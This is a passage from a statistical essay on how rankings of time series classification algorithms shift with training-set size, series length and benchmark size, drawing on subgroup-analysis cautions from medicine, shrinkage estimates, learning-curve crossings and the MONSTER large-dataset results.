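Comparing only the end groups ignores the 79 datasets in the middle. If the four training-size groups are numbered 1 to 4 and a straight line is fitted to all 142 datasets, HC2's lead falls by 0.64 of a place from each group to the next, with a standard error of 0.28. This slope is 2.3 standard errors from zero, which is slightly stronger evidence than the comparison of the end groups gives.

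All these figures are approximate. They use the spread that ranks would have if the eight algorithms were equally good. But some algorithms finish near the top or bottom more often than others, so the variance of the ranks is on average about 16% lower than the formula assumes. This makes the test slightly less likely to detect a difference than it should be. The formula also treats all datasets as independent, but the archive contains related gesture datasets, which makes the test too likely to find a difference. The average ranks don't show how large either error is for this pair.

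An exact test needs the accuracies on each dataset, which are in the public result files that Gusev and Zaytsev used for 112 of the datasets. The test subtracts MR-Hydra's accuracy from HC2's on each dataset and compares the mean difference between the small-training-set and large-training-set groups. It then shuffles the datasets between the two groups several thousand times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by as much. This test also avoids the problem that Benavoli and colleagues identified, because it doesn't use the other six algorithms' results.

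### How a search through subgroups finds false winners

The 3% figure would be right if someone had chosen HC2, MR-Hydra and training-set size before seeing any results. But the study reported three characteristics, and a reversal by series length or class count would have interested readers just as much. With three chances to find a reversal, the threshold for a 5% risk of a false positive rises from 1.96 to 2.39 standard errors. Neither the comparison of the end groups nor the fitted line reaches that threshold.

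A reader who looks through the whole table has many more chances to find a large change produced by luck. There are 28 pairs of algorithms and three characteristics, which gives 84 changes from lowest to highest group. About four of these should exceed 1.96 standard errors by luck, but 17 do, nine for training-set size, eight for class count and none for series length. These are far from 17 separate findings, though, because one unusual average for one algorithm affects all seven of its pairs.

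A single test of the whole table avoids picking pairs to compare. It takes the distance between each algorithm's average in each subgroup and its overall average, squares it, weights it by the number of datasets in the subgroup, and adds up the results. With eight equally good algorithms and four subgroups, the total would average 21 and exceed 32.7 one time in twenty. It is 31.4 for training-set size, 31.3 for series length and 32.0 for class count. All three fall just short of 32.7 but would exceed it after an allowance for the lower variance of real ranks. So the order probably varies with each characteristic, or with something that varies alongside it. Training-set size differs from the other two in how steadily HC2's lead over MR-Hydra falls from one group to the next. For series length, most of the total comes from the two middle groups.

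A change of leader on its own is much weaker evidence. If two algorithms are equally good, each has an even chance of leading in any subgroup, and the same one leads in all four subgroups only one time in eight. A real but small advantage will also often reverse in a small subgroup. Suppose HC2's true lead over MR-Hydra were 0.24 of a place in every group, the same as its overall lead. MR-Hydra would still come out ahead on 21 datasets about 38% of the time, and in at least one of the four training-size groups about 80% of the time. HC2's larger lead over RDST, 1.29 places, would reverse on 21 datasets only about 4% of the time.

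Clinical researchers have long faced this problem, because doctors also want to know whether an average result holds for a particular patient. The ISIS-2 trial compared aspirin with a placebo in more than 17,000 people who had just had a heart attack. Within a month, 804 patients on aspirin and 1,016 on placebo had died. The investigators then divided the patients by astrological sign to show how unreliable subgroups can be. According to *Current misconception 3*, an article on subgroup results in medicine, aspirin appeared to halve the death rate among patients born under Capricorn. It had no apparent effect on those born under Libra or Gemini, of whom 150 died on aspirin and 147 on placebo. Among the other ten signs, 654 patients died on aspirin and 869 on placebo.

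We could not tell from a direct test that this result is an accident. If we treat the deaths as random counts in two equal arms, the effect of aspirin for Libra and Gemini differs from its effect for the other signs by about 2.4 standard errors, more than the 2.2 for HC2 and MR-Hydra. The difference is this large because the investigators picked the two signs with the worst results after seeing all twelve, from 66 possible pairs.

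A mistaken conclusion from a small subgroup can last for years. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin in people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain. A subgroup analysis suggested that the women, only 179 of the 585 patients, did not benefit. The US regulator approved aspirin after such attacks for men only, and did not include women until 1998.

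Training-set size is more plausible than astrology as a reason for results to differ between subgroups. Long before these comparisons, there were known reasons to expect some algorithms to gain more than others from extra examples, and the 2017 and 2024 comparisons mostly agree on which types of method gain. A result of 2.2 standard errors can reasonably strengthen an existing expectation, but it is too weak to justify a new one.

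Some published subgroups are too small to show anything. In *VTBench*, Venkatesan, Chen and Liu (2026) used image networks to classify time series drawn as line, bar, area and scatter charts, and compared the results with those of ten other methods on 31 UCR datasets. They split the datasets by class count into groups of 17, 5, 1 and 8. The group with 6 to 10 classes contains only InsectWingbeatSound, so each method's average rank there is its rank on that dataset. InceptionTime averages 11.00 in this group, the worst possible, and 4.00 in the next group up, where it is second. With 11 methods and one dataset, the standard error is 4.7 places and the critical difference is more than 14. Two methods can be at most 10 places apart, so no difference in this group could have been significant.

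The breakdown by data type has two more columns with one dataset each. The table for training-set size cannot be right, because it repeats the class-count ranks exactly and gives SoftShape eight first places in a group of two datasets. Venkatesan and colleagues also conclude that larger datasets benefit when a model combines all the charts with the original series. In the table they cite for this, the combined model is less accurate than the best single chart on all six datasets with more than 500 training series, but in another table in the same paper it is more accurate on four of the six. With only six datasets, a change in the experimental settings can reverse the conclusion.

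### How quickly rankings settle as datasets are added

Drawing random subsets of a collection of datasets shows how much rankings vary when the subsets are not chosen by a characteristic such as length or class count. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tested this for offline policy learning, in which an algorithm learns to control a robot or play a game from recorded data. They compared ten heavily tuned algorithms on 57 control datasets, then drew thousands of random subsets of different sizes. With 10 datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first 24.7% of the time. This fell to 23.8% with 12 datasets, 20.8% with 15, 15.45% with 20 and about 10% with 25.

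These rates are on the low side because Omi and colleagues counted a different winner only if it came first on both of their summary measures, and they drew each subset from the same collection they used to determine the overall winner. Two separate benchmarks of the same size would disagree more often. Among the 8,000 subsets, they also found one of 12 datasets that put the algorithm ACT clearly first, one of 10 that favoured DT, and one of 12 that favoured BCQ. The original paper on DT used 12 combinations of task and dataset for its control experiments, so subsets this small are not unusual in the field.

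The same study shows how easily a reader could mistake the effect of small samples for a real difference between subgroups. Omi and colleagues grouped the 57 datasets by what had produced the recordings, such as a human operator, a scripted controller or a trained policy. Four of the five groups had between four and eight datasets. The study measured agreement between the rankings of two groups with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 minus twice the share of algorithm pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ was about 0.17, so two groups disagreed on roughly 42% of pairs. For random groups of the same sizes, it was still only about 0.26, a disagreement on 37% of pairs. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the small size of the groups, and the source of the data adds about five percentage points.

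*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables that contain text as well as numbers, asks how close its ranking is to the one that an unlimited supply of similar tables would give. Its starting point is a model of a single pair. If the true average gap between two methods is $\Delta$, and the gap varies from dataset to dataset with standard deviation $\nu$, then a benchmark of $N$ datasets puts the pair in the right order with probability

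$$P = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{N}\,\frac{\Delta}{\nu}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Interactions enter through $\nu$. If two methods respond differently to a characteristic of the data, the gap between them varies more, and it takes more datasets to order them correctly. A weak rival can therefore be harder to rule out than a strong one. In an example from the paper, one rival trails the best method by 0.05 on average and performs well on the same datasets. Another trails by 0.20 but has a gap that varies five times as much, and it comes out ahead more often.

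*STRABLE* compared rankings from pairs of separate random subsets of tables, fitted a curve to their agreement and extrapolated. It estimates a $\tau$ with the ideal ranking of 0.863 for 27 tables, 0.903 for 54 and 0.931 for all 108, which means that about 7%, 5% and 3.5% of pairs of algorithms are in the wrong order. The estimate for 108 tables depends on a correction factor, and $\tau$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95. These estimates assume that new tables come from the same population as the old ones.

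With 3.5 places for $\nu$, the formula implies that some pairs of algorithms in the 2024 time series comparison are much harder to rank correctly than others. HC2 leads RDST by 1.29 places in average rank, so about 20 datasets would put the two in the right order 95% of the time. If HC2's true lead over MR-Hydra is 0.24, it would take about 560 datasets to reach the same reliability, and the existing 142 would put HC2 first about four times in five.

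Gusev and Zaytsev's results for time series are consistent with this. They reached a correlation of 0.95 with five datasets in a ranking of 35 methods, but that figure is an average over trials. The typical method of choosing datasets needed five on average to reach even 0.90, and 11 at the upper end of its 95% interval. To keep the average displacement to at most 1.5 rank places, it needed 11 on average and 18 at the upper end. In a collection of 30 recommender-system datasets, no method of choosing datasets reliably reached a correlation of 0.90 with 20 or fewer.

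A high correlation over 35 methods is also weak evidence that a subset ranks the best ones correctly. Averaged over subset sizes from 2 to 20, random subsets of the time series datasets reached a rank correlation of 0.92 but a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.63. A subset's reciprocal rank is 1 if it puts the right method first and 0.5 if it puts it second. The correlation stays high even when the top methods are in the wrong order, because most of the 35 methods are far enough apart for a few datasets to order them.

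### What the remedies cost

Some remedies need no new experiments. Treating training-set size as a number rather than four groups uses every dataset, but it requires an assumption about how the advantage varies with size. A straight line, for example, will miss an advantage that appears only in the middle of the range. Naming the comparison in advance, if done honestly, does not raise the threshold for significance. Correcting afterwards for every comparison someone might have noticed raises it substantially. With 84 comparisons the threshold is about 3.4 standard errors, and HC2's lead would have to change by 3.2 places between the smallest and largest training sets to reach it.

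A good way to check a subgroup's whole ranking is to compare it with rankings from random groups of the same size. *STRABLE* computes $\tau$ between the ranking in each of eight application fields and the full ranking, then repeats this for 200 random sets of tables of the same size. Only food, with six tables and a $\tau$ of 0.27, fell below the range that covered 95% of the random sets. With eight fields, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one falls below its range by luck. The random range is also wide for small groups, so the check can easily miss a field whose ranking really differs.

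A strong interaction is easy to recognise on this scale. The team compared rankings between the third of the tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most, and found a $\tau$ of about 0.09. By the paper's conversion, two separate random groups of only 27 tables would have a $\tau$ of about 0.81, and these groups were larger, with 36 tables each.

Shrinkage addresses a different problem, which is how to estimate the result for a subgroup with few datasets. It moves each subgroup's result towards the overall mean, and moves less certain results further. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) do this for individual datasets in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*. Their model analyses the results of two classifiers on all datasets together, and they report that it estimates the differences with less error than the usual average for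 each dataset alone. It also gives the probability that the two classifiers are practically equivalent, which a significance test cannot do. *Time for a change* (2016) is a tutorial on Bayesian comparisons of this kind.

The same idea works for subgroups. Let $s$ be the standard error of a subgroup's lead and $t$ the spread of the true leads between subgroups. The shrunken estimate is

$$\text{overall lead} + \frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2}\,(\text{subgroup lead} - \text{overall lead}).$$

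HC2's leads in the four training-set-size groups vary somewhat more than their standard errors explain. The excess variation corresponds to a $t$ of about 0.54, compared with an overall lead of 0.24.

| Training examples | Datasets | Observed lead | Standard error | Weight on the subgroup's own result | Shrunken lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 42 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 100–299 | 32 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
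| 300–699 | 47 | −0.09 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 700 or more | 21 | −1.04 | 0.76 | 0.34 | −0.19 |

MR-Hydra's lead on large training sets shrinks from 1.04 places to 0.19, with an uncertainty of about 0.44. On this estimate, it has about a two in three chance of truly being ahead there, so the case for recommending it is much weaker than the original table suggests.

Shrinkage lowers average error but understates real exceptions. If MR-Hydra really is a full place better on large training sets, shrinkage will remove most of that advantage from the estimate until more datasets are available. The estimate also depends on the spread $t$, which is hard to estimate from only four subgroups. With $t = 1$ instead of 0.54, MR-Hydra's estimated lead would be about 0.6.

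What to shrink towards matters even more. The formula treats the four groups as interchangeable, although they have a natural order and the leads fall steadily along it. The straight line fitted earlier puts MR-Hydra ahead by 0.83 on the largest training sets. A reader should stay close to 0.19 unless they have an independent reason to expect a trend, in which case they should stay close to 0.83.

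More datasets would settle the question, but this remedy takes the most work. For a lead of 1.04 places to be significant by itself, the subgroup would need about 43 datasets with 700 or more training examples, twice as many as the 2024 comparison had. The datasets would also have to come from different sources. Three of the eight datasets in *VTBench*'s group with the most classes, CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ, record the same movements along different axes.

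## Why rankings change with sample size

In the 2024 results, HC2's lead over MR-Hydra falls steadily as training sets grow. This trend is easier to believe because learning theory gives a separate reason to expect it. More training examples reduce one part of an algorithm's error and leave another part almost unchanged, and algorithms differ in how much of each they have.

### Bias, variance and crossing curves

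Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from one source and training the same algorithm on each. The resulting models make somewhat different predictions for a new input $x$. Variance measures how widely these predictions scatter around their own average, and bias is the gap between that average and the correct value. When the target is a number $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f(x)$ is

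$$E\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(E[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2 + E\big[(\hat f(x)-E[\hat f(x)])^2\big],$$

which is noise plus squared bias plus variance. To derive this, split the error into three gaps: from $y$ to $f(x)$, from $f(x)$ to the average prediction, and from the average prediction to the actual one. Squaring their sum gives the three terms above plus some cross products. The cross products average to zero, because the noise and the scatter are independent and each averages zero.

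A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has high bias, because more data cannot make it curve, but its variance is low. A large decision tree can fit almost any shape, so its bias is low, but changing a few training examples may change its predictions a lot.

Bias and variance separate less cleanly in classification, where a prediction is either right or wrong. Scatter that never moves a prediction across the boundary between two classes adds no error, and if the average prediction is on the wrong side, scatter can even reduce error. But variance still generally shrinks as the training set grows, because each example has less influence, while more data doesn't correct a wrong assumption.

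A learning curve shows the result by plotting an algorithm's error against the number of training examples $n$. Suppose that algorithm A makes strong assumptions and B makes weak ones, and that their errors on some problem are

$$\text{error}_A = 0.10 + \frac{0.5}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \text{error}_B = 0.04 + \frac{1.7}{\sqrt n}.$$

| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.171 | 0.280 |
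| 217 | 0.134 | 0.155 |
| 400 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.116 | 0.094 |
| 10,000 | 0.105 | 0.057 |

The curves cross where the difference in the constant terms, 0.06, equals the difference in the other terms, $1.2/\sqrt n$. That gives $\sqrt n = 20$, or $n = 400$. The median dataset in the UCR archive has 217 examples, according to *MONSTER* (Dempster, Foumani and colleagues, 2025). A would rank first on a collection of problems like this one with training sets of about that size. A user with 10,000 examples who chose A because of that ranking would make nearly twice as many errors as necessary.

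If the constants are $c_A$ and $c_B$ and the coefficients of $1/\sqrt n$ are $s_A$ and $s_B$, the crossing is at

$$n^* = \left(\frac{s_B-s_A}{c_A-c_B}\right)^2.$$

The curves cross only if the algorithm with the lower constant also has the larger coefficient. Otherwise one algorithm is better at every size. The square makes the crossing point very sensitive to the problem. If the constants differed by 0.03 instead of 0.06, the curves would cross at 1,600 examples, and if they differed by 0.01, at 14,400. Across varied datasets, A's share of wins would therefore fall gradually as training sets grew, much as HC2's lead over MR-Hydra does.

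Both constants include noise as well as bias. No algorithm can remove the noise, so only the difference between the constants reflects the algorithms. Bias can also fall as the sample grows. A decision tree adds branches when it has more examples to divide, while a linear classifier on a fixed set of inputs keeps the same form at any sample size.

Ensembles such as HC2 have a particular advantage on small training sets. If $M$ models each have variance $v$ and the correlation between any two is $\rho$, the variance of their average is

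$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

If four models, the number HC2 combines, each have variance $v$ and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average has variance $0.625v$. Averaging doesn't change the typical bias, so it helps most when variance is the main problem and helps less as the training set grows. MR-Hydra fits a linear classifier to thousands of features, whose weights are hard to estimate from a small training set, so its variance probably has more room to fall as the training set grows.

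This account fits the direction of the reversal, but it was proposed after the result was known. If HC2 had gained on large training sets, its wide range of representations would have explained that just as easily. Measuring the bias and variance of both methods at several training set sizes would test the account properly.

### Varying the training set within one dataset

Small and large datasets often differ in more than training-set size, so comparing results between them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Researchers can avoid this problem by training on samples of different sizes from one large dataset and testing on the same held-out data. Series length, class count and application domain then stay the same, and any change in the ranking comes from the training set.

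Perlich, Provost and Simonoff compared decision trees with logistic regression at different sample sizes in 2003. Logistic regression tended to be better with fewer examples and trees with more, and their learning curves often crossed within a single dataset.

In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) trained image networks on small samples from PatchCamelyon, a set of small patches cut from lymph-node scans. The task is to decide whether the centre of a patch contains cancer. They repeated the training with many random samples and splits, and tested the resulting models on a much larger set of separate images. DenseNet121 was more accurate than MobileNetV2 with 24 and 80 training images, but less accurate with 240 and 400. With 640, the difference was no longer significant.

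The ranking clearly reverses, but DenseNet121 led on the smallest samples, even though a simple reading of the theory would suggest that it needs more data because it is the larger network. The number of parameters is a poor measure of variance, which also depends on how a network is built and trained. The lead on the smallest samples also has modest practical importance. Across all training sizes, the accuracy of the three convolutional networks in the study ranged from 0.60 to 0.85, on a task where guessing gives 0.50.

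The same study shows that high variance can also affect a ranking less visibly. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews to predict their star ratings. BERT had slightly higher mean accuracy, but XLM-RoBERTa was more accurate in roughly 70% to 85% of single-split comparisons. Its mean was lower because it occasionally failed to learn. BERT ranked first in 24% of runs with one split and in 56% when results were averaged over 20 splits. A benchmark that trains each algorithm once per dataset will mostly miss such failures.

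The largest collection of learning curves for tabular data in this literature is the database described in *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), which covers 28 learners on 265 datasets. Training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% at each step, with 25 repetitions at every size. On 72 carefully selected datasets, the team found that 14.3% of curves were ill-behaved, meaning that error rose significantly somewhere as data were added, or that improvement sped up instead of tailing off. The test could produce false alarms in up to 5% of cases.

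A few learners account for most of the ill-behaved learning curves. On the full database, 58% of the curves for a support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel were ill-behaved, as were 38% of those for linear discriminant analysis, compared with less than 2% for single decision trees and for gradient boosting. The error of linear discriminant analysis is known to peak when the number of examples is about equal to the number of features, because its estimate of how the features vary together is then very unstable. The error falls again as the sample grows, so linear discriminant analysis can lose a lead over another learner and later regain it.

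Learning curves can cross without misbehaving, as the smooth curves for A and B above do. Yan and colleagues map the chance of a crossing for each pair of learners instead of giving one overall rate, and they show how crossings affect someone who selects an algorithm on small samples. They tested successive halving, a common shortcut that trains all candidates on a little data, drops the worst, and repeats with more data. They ran it on five learners whose curves rarely cross and on five whose curves often do. In the first group, it nearly always found the best learner or the runner-up. In the second, when it started with 16 examples, it missed both about 80% of the time, which is worse than the 60% expected from choosing at random. Starting with 59 examples removed most of the difference between the groups. Many of the harmful crossings therefore happen at sample sizes smaller than most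 benchmark datasets.

*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026) gives fitted curves that can be used to calculate the sample sizes at which two models swap rank. 127 graduate students each ran a fixed protocol on three of 18 tables, training six types of model on between 1% and 100% of the training rows. For each table and model, Ding fitted the curve $aN^{-b}+c$ to the pooled results, where $N$ is the number of rows. With all the data, boosting was best on half of the tables and random forests were best on a third.

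On a table of online shoppers, the two curves are

$$\text{boosting: } 1.163\,N^{-0.517}+0.062, \qquad \text{random forest: } 0.553\,N^{-0.416}+0.071.$$

Error here is 1 minus the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. At 100 training rows, the random forest has an error of 0.152 and boosting has 0.170. The error curves cross at about 310 rows, and at the full 9,864 rows the random forest has an error of 0.083 and boosting has 0.072.

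On a table of bank customers, the fitted curves for the same two model types cross twice. The random forest leads below about 770 rows, boosting leads from there to about 9,300, and the random forest leads again up to the full 36,000. After the first crossing, the curves differ by at most about 0.004, so the second crossing could easily be an artefact of the fit. Ding also found that the exponent $b$ typically varied by about 14% between students who followed the same protocol, so any crossing point is a rough estimate.

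The fits also show that simple models don't always win on small samples. On the shoppers table, the linear model does worse than both tree methods at both ends of the range. It has the highest constant of the three, 0.111, as the theory would predict for a rigid method, but its error at 100 rows is also far above that of either tree method, at about 0.27.

Both table studies used the same settings for each learner at every sample size. A user can instead tune a method to fit the data less closely when data are scarce, which lowers variance but raises bias, and flattens the start of its learning curve. Tuning probably removes some of these crossings and could shift others.

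None of these experiments compared HC2 with MR-Hydra, but their design would suit that comparison well. Researchers could draw training samples of 50, 100, 200 and so on from each of the 21 time series datasets with 700 or more training examples. Comparing results across sample sizes within each dataset would largely cancel out the differences between datasets that make small subgroups uninformative.

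### What happened on much larger collections

MONSTER allows rankings to be tested at much larger sample sizes than the UCR archive does. Its 29 datasets contain between 10,299 and about 59 million series each, so even the smallest is larger than the archive's largest training set.

Dempster and colleagues built their collection because they think the older ones have influenced the field's direction. Developers judge a new method by its average error over many small datasets, which favors methods with low variance and gives little weight to bias or the amount of computation required. They think this has "artificially disadvantaged" low-bias methods such as deep neural networks. If they are right, such methods should rank higher when the datasets are large.

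The MONSTER team ran seven methods on all 29 datasets with five-fold cross-validation, in which each method is trained five times on four fifths of the data and tested each time on a different remaining fifth. Four of the methods are neural networks. ConvTran combines convolutions with attention, a mechanism that relates distant points in a series to each other. H-InceptionTime was also in the 2024 comparison, and TempCNN and FCN are simpler convolutional networks. The other three methods are QUANT, Hydra without MultiRocket, and extremely randomised trees applied to the raw values as a naive baseline. Members of the team developed at least four of the seven methods, including QUANT, Hydra and ConvTran.

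The average ranks in the next table follow from the published counts of wins and losses.

| Method | Mean error | Average rank | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUANT | 0.188 | 3.07 | 20 hours (processor) |
| ConvTran | 0.195 | 2.79 | 5 days 6 hours (graphics card) |
| H-InceptionTime | 0.197 | 2.60 | 6 days 6 hours (graphics card) |
| Hydra | 0.227 | 4.86 | 48 minutes (graphics card) |
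| TempCNN | 0.253 | 4.33 | 2 days 9 hours (graphics card) |
| Randomised trees | 0.274 | 5.00 | 5 hours (processor) |
| FCN | 0.288 | 5.34 | 2 days 12 hours (graphics card) |

Which method ranks first depends on whether methods are compared by mean error or average rank. QUANT has the lowest mean error, but ConvTran beats it on 16 of the 29 datasets and H-InceptionTime beats it on 17, so both have better average ranks. QUANT's mean error is only 0.0074 lower than ConvTran's, a total of 0.21 over all 29 datasets. A single dataset on which ConvTran does very badly could account for that whole difference. The reduced versions of a satellite dataset of French farmland are candidates, because every method except QUANT and the randomised trees performed poorly on them. None of the differences among the top three methods is significant.

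Hydra lost to H-InceptionTime on 24 of the 29 datasets and to ConvTran on 23, and both differences are significant. This agrees with the argument about bias, because Hydra fits a linear classifier to a fixed set of features, and that classifier does not become more flexible as examples accumulate. QUANT's trees can grow with the data, and their median number of leaves ranged from 275 on a small set of brain recordings to 379,112 on a traffic dataset with 1.46 million series.

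But the results do not show that neural networks generally rise in the rankings. The neural network FCN came last, and another, TempCNN, had a higher mean error than Hydra. Both networks did especially badly on the audio datasets. QUANT, which is not a neural network, matched the two best neural networks. Being a deep network therefore does not by itself explain which methods did well here.

Showing that a ranking has changed also requires comparing the same algorithms, and only two of the eight finalists from 2024, QUANT and H-InceptionTime, were also tested on MONSTER. They were practically level in 2024 and are still statistically indistinguishable on MONSTER (p = 0.83), so the only direct comparison available shows no clear shift. HC2, MR-Hydra, RDST and WEASEL 2.0 are all missing, and without the best low-variance methods for small data, we can't tell whether such methods lose their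 lead on large data. MONSTER's results are compatible with its prediction but do not confirm it. *MONSTER* also gives learning curves within its datasets, which would be better evidence, but only for Hydra and QUANT.

MR-Hydra does best among UCR datasets with 700 or more training examples, but Hydra's poor result suggests that this lead might not extend to a million series. MR-Hydra's linear classifier could stop improving somewhere in between, while more flexible methods continue to improve. MultiRocket's additional features might prevent this, so Hydra's result alone is not enough to predict how MR-Hydra would rank.

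A dataset can also contain less information than its number of series suggests. One of MONSTER's datasets of brain recordings comes from 13 people. Its windows are 256 points long and start 32 points apart, so each shares seven eighths of its points with the next. Another dataset records the gestures of a single car mechanic. When a dataset covers several people, the folds usually keep each person's data together, so a model is tested on people it wasn't trained on. Cutting more windows from the same 13 people's recordings does little to reduce the variance that comes from having only 13 people.

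Newer results, partly from MONSTER, suggest that large datasets do not always favour more flexible models. In *A Simple State Space Model Excels at Multivariate Time Series Classification*, Saadatmand, Webb and colleagues (2026) tested networks that read a series step by step while updating an internal state. The simpler kind, S4D, applies the same update rule at every step, while the more flexible Mamba family changes the rule according to the input. On 59 datasets from MONSTER and the older multivariate archive, S4D was consistently more accurate than the Mamba models and needed less computing. The team's extension of S4D matched or beat Transformer networks with about ten times as many parameters, although Transformers were still competitive on the largest datasets.

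In theory, a restricted model can perform best at every sample size, because a restriction adds bias only if it is wrong for the data. If a fixed update rule suits most time series, it lowers variance while adding almost no bias. Saadatmand and colleagues suggest something similar as a possible explanation, but they did not test it separately.

### Running time and memory

A top-ranked algorithm can also drop out of the rankings on large datasets because it takes too long to train. HC2 already takes hundreds of hours on collections of mostly small datasets. Maniar (2025), in *The Meta-Learning Gap*, expects training on large real-world datasets to take weeks or months and considers HC2 impractical for them.

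The computation a method needs can grow much faster than the data. A method that compares every pair of training series makes about 23,000 comparisons with 217 series and 500 billion with a million. Bagnall and colleagues met this problem in 2017 with training sets of only a few thousand series, and tuned their slowest algorithms on samples.

Memory sets a separate limit. Hydra turns each series into roughly 10,000 features. At four bytes per number, the features of a million series take 40 gigabytes, and those of 59 million would take more than two terabytes. The graphics cards used for MONSTER had 48 or 80 gigabytes of memory. Dempster and colleagues therefore used a version of Hydra that computes the features while it fits the classifier, and a version of QUANT that spreads its trees over different parts of the data. Networks can also run out of memory. On one audio dataset, the team had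 to reduce the number of series H-InceptionTime processed at a time from 256 to 64.

Such limits can distort the results of the methods that are included. In the MONSTER experiments, each network could train for up to 100 passes through the data, but the team stopped it after about 24 hours or one full pass, whichever was longer. On the largest datasets, a slow network may have stopped well before it reached its best accuracy, in which case its error reflects the time limit as well as the algorithm.

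A user can shorten the training time of a slow method by training it on a sample, but the two methods are then compared at different training sizes. Suppose that B in the earlier example is slow, A is fast, and 10,000 examples are available. A trained on all of them has an error of 0.105, which B needs about 680 examples to match. If there is time to train B on only 600, its error is 0.109 and A is the better choice, although B would reach 0.057 with the full data. A ranking for large datasets should therefore state the time allowed, and a method's absence from it should not count as evidence of low accuracy.

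The other way around the problem is to build a version of the slower method that needs less computation. Maniar tried this by combining Hydra with QUANT in six ways on ten MONSTER datasets, which had between 7,898 and 1,168,774 training series. The best combination raised mean accuracy from 0.829 to 0.836 and improved accuracy on seven of the ten datasets. If improvement on each dataset were a coin flip, seven or more would improve about 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a real gain.

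A larger improvement was possible. Maniar also calculated the accuracy that would result from always choosing the correct prediction when either method made one. HC2 leads on small datasets because it combines different kinds of classifier. In this first low-compute attempt to do the same on large datasets, methods that combined the two sets of predictions achieved only 11% of the possible improvement.

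## Why series length is a poor guide to the best algorithm

The theoretical reasons to expect a ranking to change with training-set size don't carry over to series length, because the number of points in a series often depends on how somebody prepared the data. Bagnall and colleagues concluded this in 2017 about most of the UCR archive, and gave two examples. Each series in StarLightCurves has 1,024 points, but most of the series come from a few dozen measurements, with the other points filled in by calculation. HandOutlines has 2,709 points per series and contains outlines from X-ray images. The outlines differed in length until whoever prepared the dataset stretched them to match the longest, which added no information.

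Bagnall and colleagues report that shortening StarLightCurves to 512, 256 or even 128 points has no statistically significant effect on accuracy. They mention this in passing, without figures, and a non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect. The finding is still a problem for any analysis that groups datasets by length. The 2024 comparison divided its datasets at 200, 500 and 1,000 points, so the original StarLightCurves and its three shortened versions would fall into four different groups.

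If series length mostly reflects how the data were prepared, an algorithm's rank should vary widely among datasets of similar length. Bagnall and colleagues found this variation when they plotted the rank of BOSS against series length in steps of 100 points. BOSS ranked slightly better on longer series, but the improvement was much smaller than the variation within each step.

Newer collections have the same problem. The headsets used for CrowdSourced, a brain-recording dataset in MONSTER, took 2,048 measurements per second. The published data have only 128 per second, and Dempster and colleagues cut them into two-second windows, so each series has 256 points. At the original rate, the same windows would have 4,096 points.

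### What the number of points measures

The length of a series is its sampling rate (the number of measurements per second) multiplied by its duration. Neither number gives the length of the pattern that separates the classes. Suppose two spoken words differ only in a sound lasting 20 milliseconds, and each recording lasts one second. At 16,000 measurements per second (16 kHz), the series has 16,000 points and the sound takes up 320 of them, or 2%. At 4 kHz, the series has 4,000 points and the sound takes up 80, which is still 2%.

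The sampling rate does change how much time a fixed number of points covers. The speech benchmarks in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) use windows of 255 points, which cover 15.94 milliseconds at 16 kHz and 63.75 milliseconds at 4 kHz. A model limited to one window would get only part of the 20-millisecond sound at the higher rate, but all of it and some context at the lower one. However, the lower rate cannot represent frequencies above 2 kHz, half the sampling rate. If the two words differ only in a high-pitched hiss, the difference may disappear.

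A series can also be short because the recording stopped early. The first quarter of the 16 kHz recording also has 4,000 points, but it doesn't contain the sound if the sound comes later. *Time series classification for varying length series* (2019) simulates different causes of unequal length in 85 UCR datasets and compares ways of making the lengths equal again. When the lengths differed because of the sampling rate, stretching the series to a common length worked well for most classifiers. When some series stopped early, adding noise at the end was the best or second-best technique for every classifier, although stretching was also competitive. Two datasets with the same series lengths can therefore need different treatment.

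### How much of a series a network can use at once

Length matters more directly for algorithms that combine only nearby points. A convolutional network slides short filters along the series, and each further layer combines neighbouring outputs of the layer before. The receptive field is the number of input points that can affect one output. If the filters have lengths $k_1, k_2, \ldots$, cover adjacent points and move one point at a time, it is

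$$1 + \sum_i (k_i - 1).$$

FCN has filters of length 8, 5 and 3, so its receptive field is $1 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 14$ points. TempCNN has three layers of filters of length 5, so its receptive field is 13 points. H-InceptionTime's longest hand-designed filter covers 96 points, and five further layers with filters of up to 40 points extend its receptive field to 291.

The seven audio datasets in MONSTER have series of 600 to 47,998 points, with five between 2,500 and 5,000. FCN's 14-point window covers 0.35% of a 4,000-point series and 0.03% of a 47,998-point series. The longest series come from AudioMNIST, which contains recordings of 60 people saying the digits 0 to 9. Each recording lasts about a second, so 14 points cover about 0.3 milliseconds, while one vibration of a 100 Hz voice takes 10 milliseconds. FCN then averages its outputs over the whole series, so it can measure how common each very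 short shape is, but not the order in which longer sounds occur.

Dempster and colleagues speculate that small receptive fields may explain why FCN and TempCNN did so badly on the audio datasets, by limiting these networks to high-frequency features. They did not test this, for example by lengthening FCN's filters.

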